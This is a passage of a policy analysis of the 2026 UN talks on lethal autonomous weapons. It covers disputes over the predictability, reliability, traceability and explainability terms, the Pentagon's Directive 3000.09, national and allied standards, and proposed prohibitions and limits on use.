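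Some of the governments that objected had already accepted similar terms elsewhere. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, include "traceable" and "reliable". NATO, to which both the United States and Turkey belong, adopted principles in 2021 that include reliability as well as "explainability and traceability", though it asks only that AI be "appropriately" understandable. This makes it hard for NATO members to argue that the terms are too obscure to use, but it does not answer the objection from Russia, India and the Emirates, which are not members. A government can also follow such principles as policy without regarding them as conditions of lawful use.

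Another reply, from Nottingham University on 3 September, defined all four terms, according to the United Nations transcript. It defined traceability as recording, retaining and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour, and reliability as the probability that the weapon functions correctly and has its anticipated effects. It defined predictability as reliably anticipating the weapon's behaviour under foreseeable conditions, and explainability as understanding its inputs, outputs and behaviour under those conditions. The first two definitions are workable. The definition of predictability is partly circular because it uses the word "reliably". The definition of explainability does not mention reasons, so a manufacturer might claim to satisfy it with a long list of inputs and outputs.

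In March, Pakistan had rejected the demand for familiar legal terms, arguing that states should ask whether safeguards can meet the challenges of this century, not whether the words have appeared in humanitarian law before (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). The Convention's history supports this view. Ireland and the ICRC both cited Amended Protocol II, the Convention's 1996 rules on mines and booby traps, which restates general law and then adds specific technical requirements. Under its technical annex, for example, states must design anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery so that no more than 10% fail to self-destruct within 30 days and no more than one in 1,000 still work as mines after 120 days. States negotiated these numbers, which nobody could have derived from the principle of distinction.

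Unlike the precedent, paragraph 40(c) had no numbers and no method of measurement. Numbers would be harder to set for a recogniser than for a mine, because a mine's timer fails at a similar rate in most fields, whereas a recogniser's errors depend heavily on its surroundings. Norway thought the wording was clear enough for its purpose, because the paragraph used "should" and only offered a starting point for later work. It added that nobody can settle every interpretation of a concept.

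Utrecht University and its partner suggested avoiding the disputed words by covering their substance elsewhere in the text. In their view, predictability was covered by paragraph 32, which prohibits using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate. Reliability was covered by the provisions on testing and on bias in data sets, and explainability by the requirement that people understand the weapons. Only traceability was not well covered elsewhere, so they proposed their sentence on logs. But several of these other provisions were also disputed. Israel wanted to remove "anticipated" from paragraph 32, and the United States opposed that paragraph as unclear and repetitive. Changing the terms could not resolve the disagreement because it was partly about what states should be required to do.

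### What "adequately" leaves open

In den Bosch had removed the qualifier "adequate" in August because he considered it ambiguous. Turkey wanted it back because it feared that the text would otherwise set an absolute standard. France proposed putting "adequately" before "predictable, explainable and traceable", and said that a qualifier of this kind came from the Group's 2023 report. The United Kingdom preferred "sufficiently" before "predictable". Australia, Singapore and Japan also supported a qualifier. Norway was willing to consider one but did not think it strictly necessary, because nobody reading the text in good faith would take it to require certainty. The next day Pakistan confirmed that it was not seeking absolute predictability, which it agreed was unattainable.

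So even the paragraph's strongest supporters did not defend the absolute standard that Turkey feared. Turkey treated "adequately", "sufficiently" and "to the extent feasible" as interchangeable, but the last sets a different standard. A weapon is adequately reliable if it is reliable enough for its intended purpose, whereas it is reliable "to the extent feasible" if engineers could not make it more so. Suppose that the best available recogniser wrongly matches 5% of civilian vehicles, and that a lawful search of a particular town would require a rate below 0.1%. The weapon would be as reliable as is feasible, but not reliable enough to use lawfully in that town.

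The text would also have to say who must be able to predict the weapon's behaviour, since its engineers may foresee errors that would surprise an operator. The wording that delegations read out from paragraph 40(c) did not specify this. The GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 was clearer, recommending measures to ensure that "those responsible for their use" could adequately anticipate and control the weapons' effects. The United Kingdom's September proposal called for performance, behaviour and outputs to be explainable to the people who make decisions about developing and using a system.

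Australia came closest to saying what the weapon must be adequate for. It wanted systems to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to ensure that their functioning and effects comply with humanitarian law. The required level of predictability and explainability would then rightly rise with the danger to civilians. But a government that already considers its weapons lawful could conclude that they are, by definition, predictable enough.

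A requirement can be checked if it specifies the user, the place, the error and the evidence, but not if it relies only on an adverb such as "sufficiently". For example, a state might require a commander to be 95% confident, based on trials in similar surroundings, that a munition will mistake fewer than one in 1,000 of the civilian vehicles it encounters for targets. A different figure would suit a ship's gun. Governments could argue about the figures, but an inspector or a military lawyer could establish whether a weapon met them.

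### From the December draft to the adopted report

The four words appeared only briefly in the 2026 drafts, and their place there was not settled. The December version used none of them but included some of their substance. It recommended that people understand the weapons' capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects, and called for "understandable human-machine interfaces" and for mechanisms to investigate incidents. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that In den Bosch presented his changes to the rolling text on 28 January 2026, at an online meeting for observers such as campaign groups and states outside the Convention.

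The four concepts had returned by the summer. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) described requirements, including that weapons be "adequately predictable and reliable", which it considered essential to meaningful human control and to compliance in practice. When the Group met, France and Stop Killer Robots both welcomed the return of the concepts.

The version of 3 September, known as Rev.1, changed the paragraph again and renumbered it 39(c). According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch told delegations that morning that he had tried to clarify what the concepts required in this context. He had also amended the opening of paragraph 39 to say that states should ensure that a weapon "can be understood", because it is difficult to ensure that people understand it. The United States had used the same words in its proposal the day before.

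| Version | Predictable | Reliable | Traceable | Explainable | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | No | No | No | No | People understand the weapons |
| 5 June 2026, with the August suggestions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | People understand the weapons |
| 3 September 2026 (Rev.1) | Yes | Yes, "adequately" | Yes | No | People can understand the weapons |

The new wording satisfied few of the states that had argued about it. "Adequately" now qualified "reliable", the least disputed term, but no longer qualified "predictable". According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey asked that afternoon for a qualifier before "predictable" too. Chile, Peru, Austria and Pakistan regretted the loss of "explainable". The United States preferred to delete the whole subparagraph, but was willing to work on the concepts if others were prepared to spend more time on them. Israel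 supported deletion and objected in particular to "traceable".

The United States wanted paragraphs 39 to 41 to state that their purpose was compliance with humanitarian law, and Pakistan and Ireland were open to that. Pakistan saw this connection as the whole point of the four terms. But nobody had wording that would have kept the four terms and satisfied the United States, and In den Bosch set the paragraph aside for further work.

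Rev.1 also weakened part of the basis for Pakistan's argument. The paragraph on internal mechanisms for dealing with incidents had previously mentioned investigation and reporting. The United Kingdom noticed that those words were gone and that the sentence no longer gave the mechanisms' purpose. States that are not asked to investigate have less reason to keep the records an investigation would need.

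The last changes came on 4 September. By then, another renumbering had moved the provision on legal reviews from paragraph 38 to paragraph 37, as Turkey's statement in the United Nations transcript shows. In den Bosch suspended the formal meeting and asked the parties to finalise the report in another room that evening. The public debates therefore do not show which of the three remaining words, "predictable", "reliable" and "traceable", entered the adopted text, which UNODA lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

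In den Bosch named none of them the following week, when he presented the report to the preparatory session for the Review Conference. According to the United Nations transcript, he said the measures against risk rest on a requirement that the weapons' use and anticipated effects "in different circumstances can be understood".

This requirement covers part of what Pakistan wanted. It extends to effects, and its reference to different circumstances gives states a reason to ask how a weapon tested in the desert will behave in snow. But a weapon "can be understood" even if the officer who launches it does not understand it. The requirement also does not help investigators, because a state could understand a munition thoroughly before launch, keep no record of the attack, and be unable to explain afterwards why it struck a farm truck.

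## The case that engineering and existing law are enough

The September report left each government largely free to decide how well its people must understand an autonomous weapon and what records they must keep. Several governments want to keep that freedom. They regard the faults of these weapons as ordinary engineering problems that better design, testing and training reduce. They also hold that existing law forbids using a weapon that nobody can direct lawfully. They argue that autonomy can make attacks more precise and that early bans would prevent those gains.

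### The argument and the governments behind it

The Pentagon treats the failures of an autonomous weapon much as aviation engineers treat those of an aircraft. Its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), lists coding errors, jamming, decoys, human error and unanticipated situations as causes of failure. Developers must reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" rather than to zero, which would mean never firing. Aviation regulators also accept some risk. They ask manufacturers to show that a failure that would destroy the aircraft will happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Turkey's objection to absolute predictability rests on the same idea. According to the United Nations transcript of 2 September, the United Arab Emirates wanted a text built on legal reviews, testing, training, sufficient predictability and reliability,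 and national accountability mechanisms.

The legal part of the argument starts with Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, which prohibits attacks with weapons that an attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective. The ICRC regards this rule as binding on all states. In September the United States said that the rules on attacks apply regardless of the technology used. India added that humanitarian law generally prohibits uses of weapons, and had reservations about extending the draft's prohibitions to manufacture, stockpiling and transfer.

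This creates a dilemma for supporters of a new treaty. If the treaty prohibits only weapons that nobody can use lawfully, it adds nothing to existing law. If it prohibits more, it also bans weapons that a commander could have used lawfully, perhaps including some that would have killed fewer civilians than the alternative.

The United States set out the claim about precision most fully in a 2018 working paper on humanitarian benefits. The paper described munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves, software that makes commanders more aware of civilians, better estimates of an attack's effects, automated target identification and engagement, and robots that do not need to fire immediately in self-defense. Russia argued in a 2019 paper that autonomous weapons could reduce errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state. Israel has also asked delegations to keep an open mind about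 the benefits.

The same governments conclude that early prohibitions would do harm. At the preparatory session for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Russia saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions. India warned against stigmatizing emerging technologies and impeding legitimate research and peaceful uses.

These governments agree less on what should happen next. Russia accepts that people must control the weapons, but wants each state to choose the forms and methods of control. It also opposed the draft's paragraph on national mechanisms for investigating violations, which it saw as interference in internal affairs. Russia objects more to common obligations than to the engineering, and its own 2022 working paper listed limits on targets, duration and area among suitable methods of control.

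India called the September elements a strong foundation and wants states to discuss in the Group how they put these elements into practice. The United States went further and proposed several more years of work on how existing rules apply and which measures states should take, with subgroups for legal and technical questions. It also wants states to exchange their national practice voluntarily, which it expects to inform an instrument and build confidence. The American position therefore leaves room for much new text, provided it creates no duties beyond existing law.

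### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The American directive is the most detailed public example of how a state might manage these risks on its own. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Under the January 2023 version, a new munition that searches an area for enemy radars would go through the following steps.

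1. Engineers design it so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that nobody has to control the weapon manually. A person can assess the surroundings and decide to deploy it, and it can then operate autonomously.
2. The engineers also build in limits. The munition must complete its engagements within a time and an area that fit the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask an operator for further input. Scharre (2023) points out that the original version limited only the time.
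3. Before formal development, two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design, the test plans, the risk to anything other than the target, and a preliminary legal review.
4. Testers try the munition in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries" who take practicable countermeasures. They look for behaviour that nobody anticipated, test the software against cyber attacks, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it on new data.
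5. Before fielding, three senior officials examine the test results, the operators' training, the controls, the completed legal review and the arrangements for monitoring.
6. After fielding, the armed service watches for changes in the design or surroundings that call for more tests. A modified munition needs both senior reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

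This procedure addresses brittleness and enemy action more thoroughly than any clause in the 2026 drafts. The United States also already does at home some of what it resisted in Geneva. The directive requires legal reviews of modified weapons, and technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. However, American officials can change or waive their own policy much more easily than they could a treaty.

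The directive gives no figure for how safe a weapon must be. It requires measures that "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as intended. The Arms Control Association finds that phrase six times in the 2023 text and nowhere in the original. Scharre considers it a softer requirement than the earlier "ensure". It is also more realistic, because testing can never rule out a wrong strike. But confidence is sufficient only in relation to some standard, and the directive leaves the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

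### Exemptions, waivers and the order to revise the directive

Many weapons do not need the two senior reviews, although they still go through ordinary testing and legal review.

| Weapon | Senior review | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that homes in on a vehicle its pilot has selected | No | It has no autonomous mode |
| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles approaching a crewed ship | No | It defends people locally against objects |
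| Supervised gun that protects an uncrewed boat from drones | No | The directive also exempts the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles |
| Jammer that disables drones by itself | No | It uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |
| Munition that searches an area for radars | Yes, twice | It selects targets itself and attacks |
| The same munition after retraining to find trucks | Yes, twice again | The new targets fall outside the earlier approval |

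The exemptions mostly make sense, since a gun that intercepts missiles over the sea poses less danger than a munition that searches a town. But a Patriot battery in automatic mode could also qualify for an exemption, because it defends a base with people in it against fast attacks and its operators can intervene. Patriots killed three allied airmen in 2003 in roughly that role. So whether a weapon is used for defence or attack is an imperfect guide to how dangerous it is.

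The 2012 version of the directive explicitly banned semi-autonomous drones from choosing new targets after losing contact. The 2023 version instead exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously. A drone that starts to select targets when the enemy jams its link would need that review, but officials could approve it.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, which Human Rights Watch (2023) called a significant loophole. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which collects AI legislation, lists a provision that would require the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees of any waiver within 30 days and give its reason and expected duration. This would make a hasty waiver harder to conceal from Congress, though it would not prevent one.

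The 2023 version did not prohibit any class of autonomous weapon. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that it turned a vague review process into a procedure developers could follow, without adding major new limits. On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered another update within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline fell on 3 September, the day before states adopted their report in Geneva. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so outsiders can judge only the 2023 text.

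Analysts disagreed about what the update should change. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favoured a more modest revision than CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which argued that the definition of an autonomous weapon system should also cover software that combines sensor data, selects targets and directs other weapons. The broader definition would close a gap, because officials who review each munition but not the program that sends hundreds of them to their targets may overlook the part of the system that makes the most consequential errors.

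### Allied principles and the military AI summits

If each state manages these risks by itself, the results depend heavily on how similar the national standards are. At the September preparatory session, Austria warned that many national approaches and interpretations could undermine international law, according to the United Nations transcript.

The British policy resembles the American one. In 2022 the United Kingdom ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". A 2024 defence ministry directive on dependable AI added rules on testing and risk assessment, and required defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for them. Both countries' policies rely on the word "appropriate", and a commander who sets tight limits before launch might satisfy either. Two governments could follow such policies in good faith and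 still disagree about whether a particular munition is acceptable.

NATO's 2021 principles for military AI cover lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Reliability requires well-defined uses and testing across a system's life cycle. Governability means that people can detect unintended behaviour and disengage or deactivate the system. In 2022 NATO set up a review board to help put the principles into practice, and the board began work on a certification standard. NATO's revised 2024 strategy still aimed to build up a shared system for testing and evaluation, so allies had agreed on the properties they wanted several years before they had common ways to measure them.

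The United States tried to win over a wider group with the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in February 2023 and revised that November. Its ten measures include legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, training against automation bias, and testing. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia, China and India had not. The declaration is not binding and does not provide for inspections.

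The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 states, including the United States and China, supported a general call to action in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, 61 states endorsed a more specific blueprint, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states attending signed a declaration of 20 principles, and neither the United States nor China was among them, Reuters reported.

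These texts share a vocabulary, which helps officials compare their procedures. But support fell as the summits moved from general appeals to more concrete commitments, and the states with the largest AI programmes were among those that did not join. A government can also change the vocabulary on its own. The Pentagon's AI principles of 2020 include traceability, but the White House memorandum requires AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and omits both traceability and explainability. The memorandum sets a demanding standard for robustness, which includes performance outside the intended operating conditions, but an army could meet all four requirements and still be unable to reconstruct an attack.

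Defenders of national standards can reply that armies need different standards because they fight in different places with different weapons. This is a good reason to let the figures vary, but it does not explain why states could not agree on how to measure and report them.

### Whether autonomy makes attacks more precise

An accurate weapon lands close to its aim point, but the aim point may be wrong. Let *q* be the probability that a weapon strikes the wrong object, *w* the number of civilians it then harms, and *c* the number it harms when it strikes the right one. The expected harm per strike is

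qw + (1 − q)c.

In a hypothetical example, a human crew picks the wrong vehicle 2% of the time and harms five civilians when it does. When it strikes the right vehicle, its bomb still harms 0.5 civilians on average. The expected harm is 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 0.5, or 0.59 civilians per strike. An autonomous munition with a smaller warhead reduces the harm from correct strikes to 0.1, but picks the wrong vehicle 10% of the time. Its expected harm is 0.10 × 5 + 0.90 × 0.1, which is also 0.59, because the additional misidentifications cancel out the reduced harm from correct strikes.

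Much of the harm in war comes from aiming at the wrong target. On 29 August 2021, an American missile in Kabul hit the car its crew had aimed at and killed ten civilians, because people had mistaken an aid worker for an attacker. A New York Times investigation of American air strikes in Iraq and Syria that year found that misidentification was a major factor in 17% of the incidents whose sites its reporters visited, and that these incidents accounted for nearly a third of the civilian casualties.

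These errors partly support the case for autonomy because people made them. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that machines could behave better than soldiers because they feel no anger and can hold their fire when their own survival is at stake. He cited a 2006 US Army survey in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. But Arkin also supported a moratorium until machines could at least match human performance. No government appears to have published a test in which an autonomous weapon wrongly selected fewer civilians than a trained crew judging the same scenes. The high hit rates of guided drones in Ukraine do not show that machines select targets better than people, because in most cases a pilot had chosen the target.

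The best evidence of a humanitarian benefit comes from defensive systems. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where an incoming rocket will land and normally intercepts only those heading for populated or otherwise important areas. The software works faster than people could and protects civilians, and its targets have nobody on board. This does not show that software would be as good at finding fighters in a town.

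A ban on autonomous attacks would also preserve most of the benefits described in the 2018 American paper. A munition can destroy itself on a timer, and software can warn a commander about civilians, while a person still selects every target. Of the benefits described, only automated target engagement clearly depends on the disputed kind of autonomy. India's concern about research is a stronger objection to a ban on development than to limits on use.

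The fear of banning a technology too early has a long history. In 1899 the American delegate William Crozier persuaded the Hague peace conference to make its ban on dropping explosives from balloons last only five years, arguing that later aircraft might strike more accurately and so shorten wars. Bombing did become far more accurate, but only after it had killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in the Second World War.

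Reducing the harm from each strike may not reduce the total harm. If an autonomous munition halves the expected civilian harm per strike, but its low price leads an army to carry out three times as many strikes, total expected harm rises by half. Advocates can answer that commanders decide how often to attack and that the law applies to each attack. But a government that promises fewer civilian casualties from autonomy is making a claim about the whole war, so it would need to count casualties across the whole war.

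### What outsiders can check

The comparison with aviation is less reassuring on oversight. Independent regulators certify the aircraft that airlines fly, and investigators usually publish the causes of a crash. The Pentagon develops, tests, approves and uses its own weapons, and publishes little about the results. Human Rights Watch cites a spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that the directive had not yet required any weapon to undergo the senior review. In 2023 the department would not tell the Associated Press whether it was assessing any fully autonomous weapon under the directive. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how strict the reviews are, or whether they have ever led officials to reject a weapon.

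Secrecy has a legitimate purpose, because an enemy who learns that a munition misses half its targets in snow will move when it snows. The department also answers to Congress, which in the defence act for 2025 required annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. But a government could publish how many kinds of civilian object it tests against, how many independent trials it runs and what error rate it tolerates, without revealing the conditions in which a particular weapon fails. The voluntary exchanges that the United States proposes would be a good place to start, if governments shared test results there as well as descriptions of their procedures.

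### Competition and the time for testing

The incentives to move quickly have grown. CSIS reports a request of about 54 billion dollars for 2027 for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body founded in late 2025 with a budget of 225 million dollars. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the command is meant to address an acquisition system that does not keep pace with technological change. Two days later a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force rejected "a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). In November Hegseth reissued guidance intended to reform the lengthy approval of counter-drone weapons (Vincent,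 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

None of this proves that the department has shortened the tests of a particular weapon, and speed is easier to justify for weapons that shoot down drones than for most others. More worrying, in May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the office that oversees operational testing by about half, to 46 people, saying that this removed duplicated work. The directive makes this office responsible for setting realistic test standards for autonomous weapons and judging whether major programmes meet them. It now has fewer people to do this for a growing number of weapons.

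Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised a further danger in a letter to Hegseth a week after the White House ordered the update. If the department fields weapons hastily, an adversary might manipulate them into killing allied troops or civilians so that the host country withdraws American access to its bases and airspace. A single such incident could benefit the adversary more than destroying the weapon would. Gallego asked whether the department had assessed this risk and how it was balancing speed against it.

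Supporters of rapid adoption still want testing. The White House memorandum also orders officials to develop standard methods of testing and evaluation within 120 days, and plans a test range for AI. CSIS argues that the United States should experiment now in its own training and exercises, because Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine and "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". This is the best reply to the charge of haste, because soldiers who use a system in many exercises are likely to find faults that a short formal trial would miss. CSIS weakens its case by claiming both that Russia already fields fully autonomous systems and that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a weapon. If the second claim is right, there is more time to test than the first suggests.

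Congress has not settled how to balance safeguards on autonomous weapons with wider use of them. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. The bill would put human judgment and responsibility into a legal framework for autonomous weapons, but it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Safeguards written into law would be harder for the Pentagon to relax without consulting Congress, though they would not bind other countries.

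### What a new rule could add to existing law

The Philippines told the Group in September that its members were divided between those that consider existing humanitarian law sufficient and those that want further safeguards because the weapons are so complex. Ireland replied to the first camp that humanitarian law is a minimum that states can add to, and pointed to the Convention's rules on mines.

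Ireland's reply shows that states may go beyond existing law, but not that they should. Traffic law offers a better answer to the objection that new rules would be either redundant or excessive. Governments prohibit dangerous driving and also set speed limits. These limits prohibit some safe driving, but drivers misjudge their own skill, and police can measure speed more easily than danger. A limit on how long a munition may search near a town would likewise prohibit some attacks that existing law allows, but it could save lives if commanders often overestimate how well they understand their weapons.

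Governments that oppose new rules can reply that nobody has shown such overconfidence to be common, and that nobody can reliably enforce rules on states the way police enforce speed limits. Under new rules, they can argue, careful armies would give up useful weapons while careless ones kept them. The enforcement objection is stronger against a rule on software, which a government can hide, than against a rule on where armies may use these weapons, because witnesses can often see where a munition struck.

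## Preventive rules: prohibitions, limits on use and what states have agreed

Governments that want new rules accept that the rules would forbid some attacks that existing law allows. They doubt that engineers can make target recognition based on machine learning predictable enough to use near civilians, and they want limits in place before the weapons become common. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries that support a legally binding instrument. Most proposals would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the others.

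### The case for acting before weapons fail

Because testers cannot find every error in a recogniser beforehand, engineers often learn of a particular one only after a weapon has made it.

By then the weapon may have repeated the error many times. Suppose, with invented figures, that an army carries out 1,000 autonomous strikes a week, that 0.5% of them hit the wrong object, and that investigators eventually confirm one wrong strike in four. On average, the first one they confirm will be the fourth. If confirmation takes four weeks, the army makes another 20 wrong strikes in the meantime, for a total of about 24 before it stops. Halving either the error rate or the delay would reduce the total to about 14.

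An army could limit this harm by fielding a few munitions at first, far from civilians, and using more only if they perform well. Supporters of a treaty reply that armies under pressure skip such steps and that existing law does not specifically require them. Since existing law sets no maximum error rate and no minimum number of tests, two conscientious military lawyers could read the same test results and disagree about whether the law allows a munition to search a particular town.

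The argument is much stronger for a munition that searches a town than for a ship's gun that fires at missiles, and few of its supporters want to ban both. Associated Press' *UN warns world is 'dangerously close' to letting machines autonomously target* (2026) reports that a joint UN and ICRC appeal in August called for bans and restrictions but not for a blanket ban.

### The two-tier approach

The ICRC set out the best-known version of these rules in May 2021. It recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects cannot be "sufficiently understood, predicted and explained" and those that apply force against people. For all others, it recommended limiting the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which they are used, for example to those where no civilians are present. It also recommended that people be able to supervise the weapons and deactivate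 them in time.

Diplomats call this combination of prohibitions and restrictions the two-tier approach. France said after the September session that the adopted report confirmed this approach, according to the United Nations transcript. But governments that use the same label disagree about what to prohibit. In 2023 the United States and several allies proposed draft articles whose prohibitions were based on existing humanitarian law and would mainly have clarified it.

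The ICRC's 2021 test depends on what people know before an attack. A munition that nobody understands would fail even if, by luck, it hit only tanks. The test also covers weapons "designed or used" in an unpredictable way, so the same munition could be prohibited over a city but permitted over the open sea.

By 2026 the ICRC was defending a weaker rule. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep paragraph 32 of the July draft report, which prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. This wording does not require explanations or mention development, and it takes its standard from existing law. The ICRC nevertheless considered the draft strong enough to start negotiations from, and hoped to add stricter rules during them.

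### China's criteria for unacceptable weapons

China also favours prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest, but it would prohibit far fewer. In a 2022 working paper, it listed five characteristics of an "unacceptable" system: it carries enough force to kill, no person intervenes or controls it at any point in its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. China considered a highly autonomous weapon acceptable if it stayed under human control and people could suspend it at any time.

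The paper did not make clear whether a system needs all five characteristics to be unacceptable. A single characteristic cannot be enough, since almost every weapon has the first. The following table assumes that China requires all five.

| Weapon | ICRC's 2021 recommendations | China's 2022 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that fires at missiles, with a crew able to stop it | Permitted within limits | Acceptable |
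| Munition that searches for radars and obeys an order to abort | Permitted within limits if users understand its effects | Acceptable |
| Munition that searches for soldiers and obeys an order to abort | Prohibited | Acceptable |
| Munition that learns new targets in flight and ignores orders to abort | Prohibited | Unacceptable only if it also kills indiscriminately |

Few armies would want a weapon that met all five criteria, and existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. China could therefore support such a ban without giving up much. The criterion about learning is more useful on its own. A rule requiring engineers to freeze a weapon's target-recognition software before launch would prevent a serious kind of unpredictability, and engineers could check whether a weapon complied.

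### People as targets, and objects that change status

In August the ICRC regretted that the draft did not prohibit weapons that target people directly. It found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of violations. Even if an army used the weapon only against trenches in areas that civilians have left, the weapon would have to recognise immediately when soldiers there were surrendering or wounded. The ICRC also feared that police forces would use such weapons and that armed groups would acquire them.

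Its proposed prohibition covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The quoted wording resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the Convention's rules. A munition could still attack a crewed tank, because its target profile would describe the tank.

The argument about surrender depends partly on what machines can do today. A future system might recognise raised hands more reliably than a frightened soldier at night, and states could then revisit the ban at one of the Convention's regular review conferences. States would find it harder to withdraw weapons that armies had already bought by the thousand than to revisit a ban.

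The ICRC also wanted to restore a rule that was in the GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 but had been dropped by July. The rule would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. As an example of the danger, the ICRC describes a bus that has carried troops but returns to civilian use before the strike. If a recogniser identifies vehicles correctly 99% of the time, and one in ten such buses has returned to civilian use by the time a munition finds it, about 11% of the munition's strikes on supposed troop buses will be wrong. A perfect recogniser would reduce this only to 10%, because the remaining errors come from outdated information about the buses.

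The rule would avoid most errors of this kind, since a tank rarely becomes a civilian vehicle, but it would not prevent a recognition system from misidentifying a tractor as a tank. It would also stop armies from using autonomous weapons against a bridge or an office building that the enemy is using, though a person could still select those targets.

### Limits on area, time and scale

A weapon that searches a larger area for longer encounters more civilians, so limits on area and duration would reduce the number of wrong strikes even if target recognition never improved. A treaty could set these limits itself or require commanders to set them. The December draft took the second approach by calling for a defined perimeter. The Pentagon's directive also lets the people who design and use the weapon set the figures, so an American commander who follows it would have little difficulty complying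 with such a treaty rule.

Fixed limits would change more, but a maximum search time of two hours, for example, might be far too long above a town and needlessly short above the ocean. States could set different limits for different surroundings, such as no autonomous search in towns, a short search over farmland and a longer one at sea. They would then have to agree on what counts as a town. The Convention's 1980 rules on incendiary weapons might help, because they restrict attacks within a "concentration of civilians" and define that term to include inhabited parts of cities, towns and villages.

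A limit on scale would set the number of strikes a weapon or group of weapons may carry out before a person authorises more. If a swarm carries 200 warheads and a fault makes it misidentify every target, a limit of four strikes per authorisation caps the wrong strikes at four, provided that someone checks the results before authorising more. In a fast naval battle, waiting for authorisation could lead to the loss of the ship, so the limit suits weapons that hunt for targets better than weapons that defend against incoming missiles.

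### The mine precedent

Critics object that words such as "sufficiently" are too vague for a prohibition. Humanitarian law already uses vague words, including "excessive" in the rule on proportionality, and commanders apply them. But a vague prohibition of unpredictable weapons would leave each government to judge its own weapons.

States have solved a similar problem before. The Convention's original mine protocol of 1980 allowed forces to scatter mines from aircraft or artillery if each mine had an "effective" neutralising mechanism, or if the forces could accurately record where the mines were. It set no limit on how often an "effective" mechanism could fail. In 1996, Amended Protocol II replaced that word with its numerical limits for scattered anti-personnel mines. No more than 10% may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

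Both figures apply to the same design. If 10% of the mines fail to self-destruct, a backup that fails independently can fail in at most 1% of cases if the design is to meet the 0.1% limit, because 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The backup can be as simple as a battery that runs down. By the 3/n rule, testers need about 30 trials without a failure to support the 10% figure and about 3,000 to support the 0.1% figure. The same protocol requires anti-personnel mines to give a metal detector a signal at least as strong as that from eight grams of iron.

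Ireland cited this precedent in September. It is a good one because the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Turkey all joined the protocol and so accepted precise technical limits beyond the general rules.

States could apply a standard of this kind to some parts of an autonomous weapon with little change. They might require that no more than one munition in 1,000 can still attack after its authorised time ends, or leaves its authorised area. The standard for area would also have to specify the jamming and false signals that testers must use.

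Error rates in recognition depend on the surroundings, so states could agree on a reference test with, say, 20 kinds of protected object, from ambulances to farm machinery, each in five conditions such as snow and smoke. Showing an error rate below one in 1,000 for each of the 100 combinations would take about 300,000 independent trials without a failure. That is possible with recorded images but not with live flights. Developers could tune their software to the test if they knew its contents.

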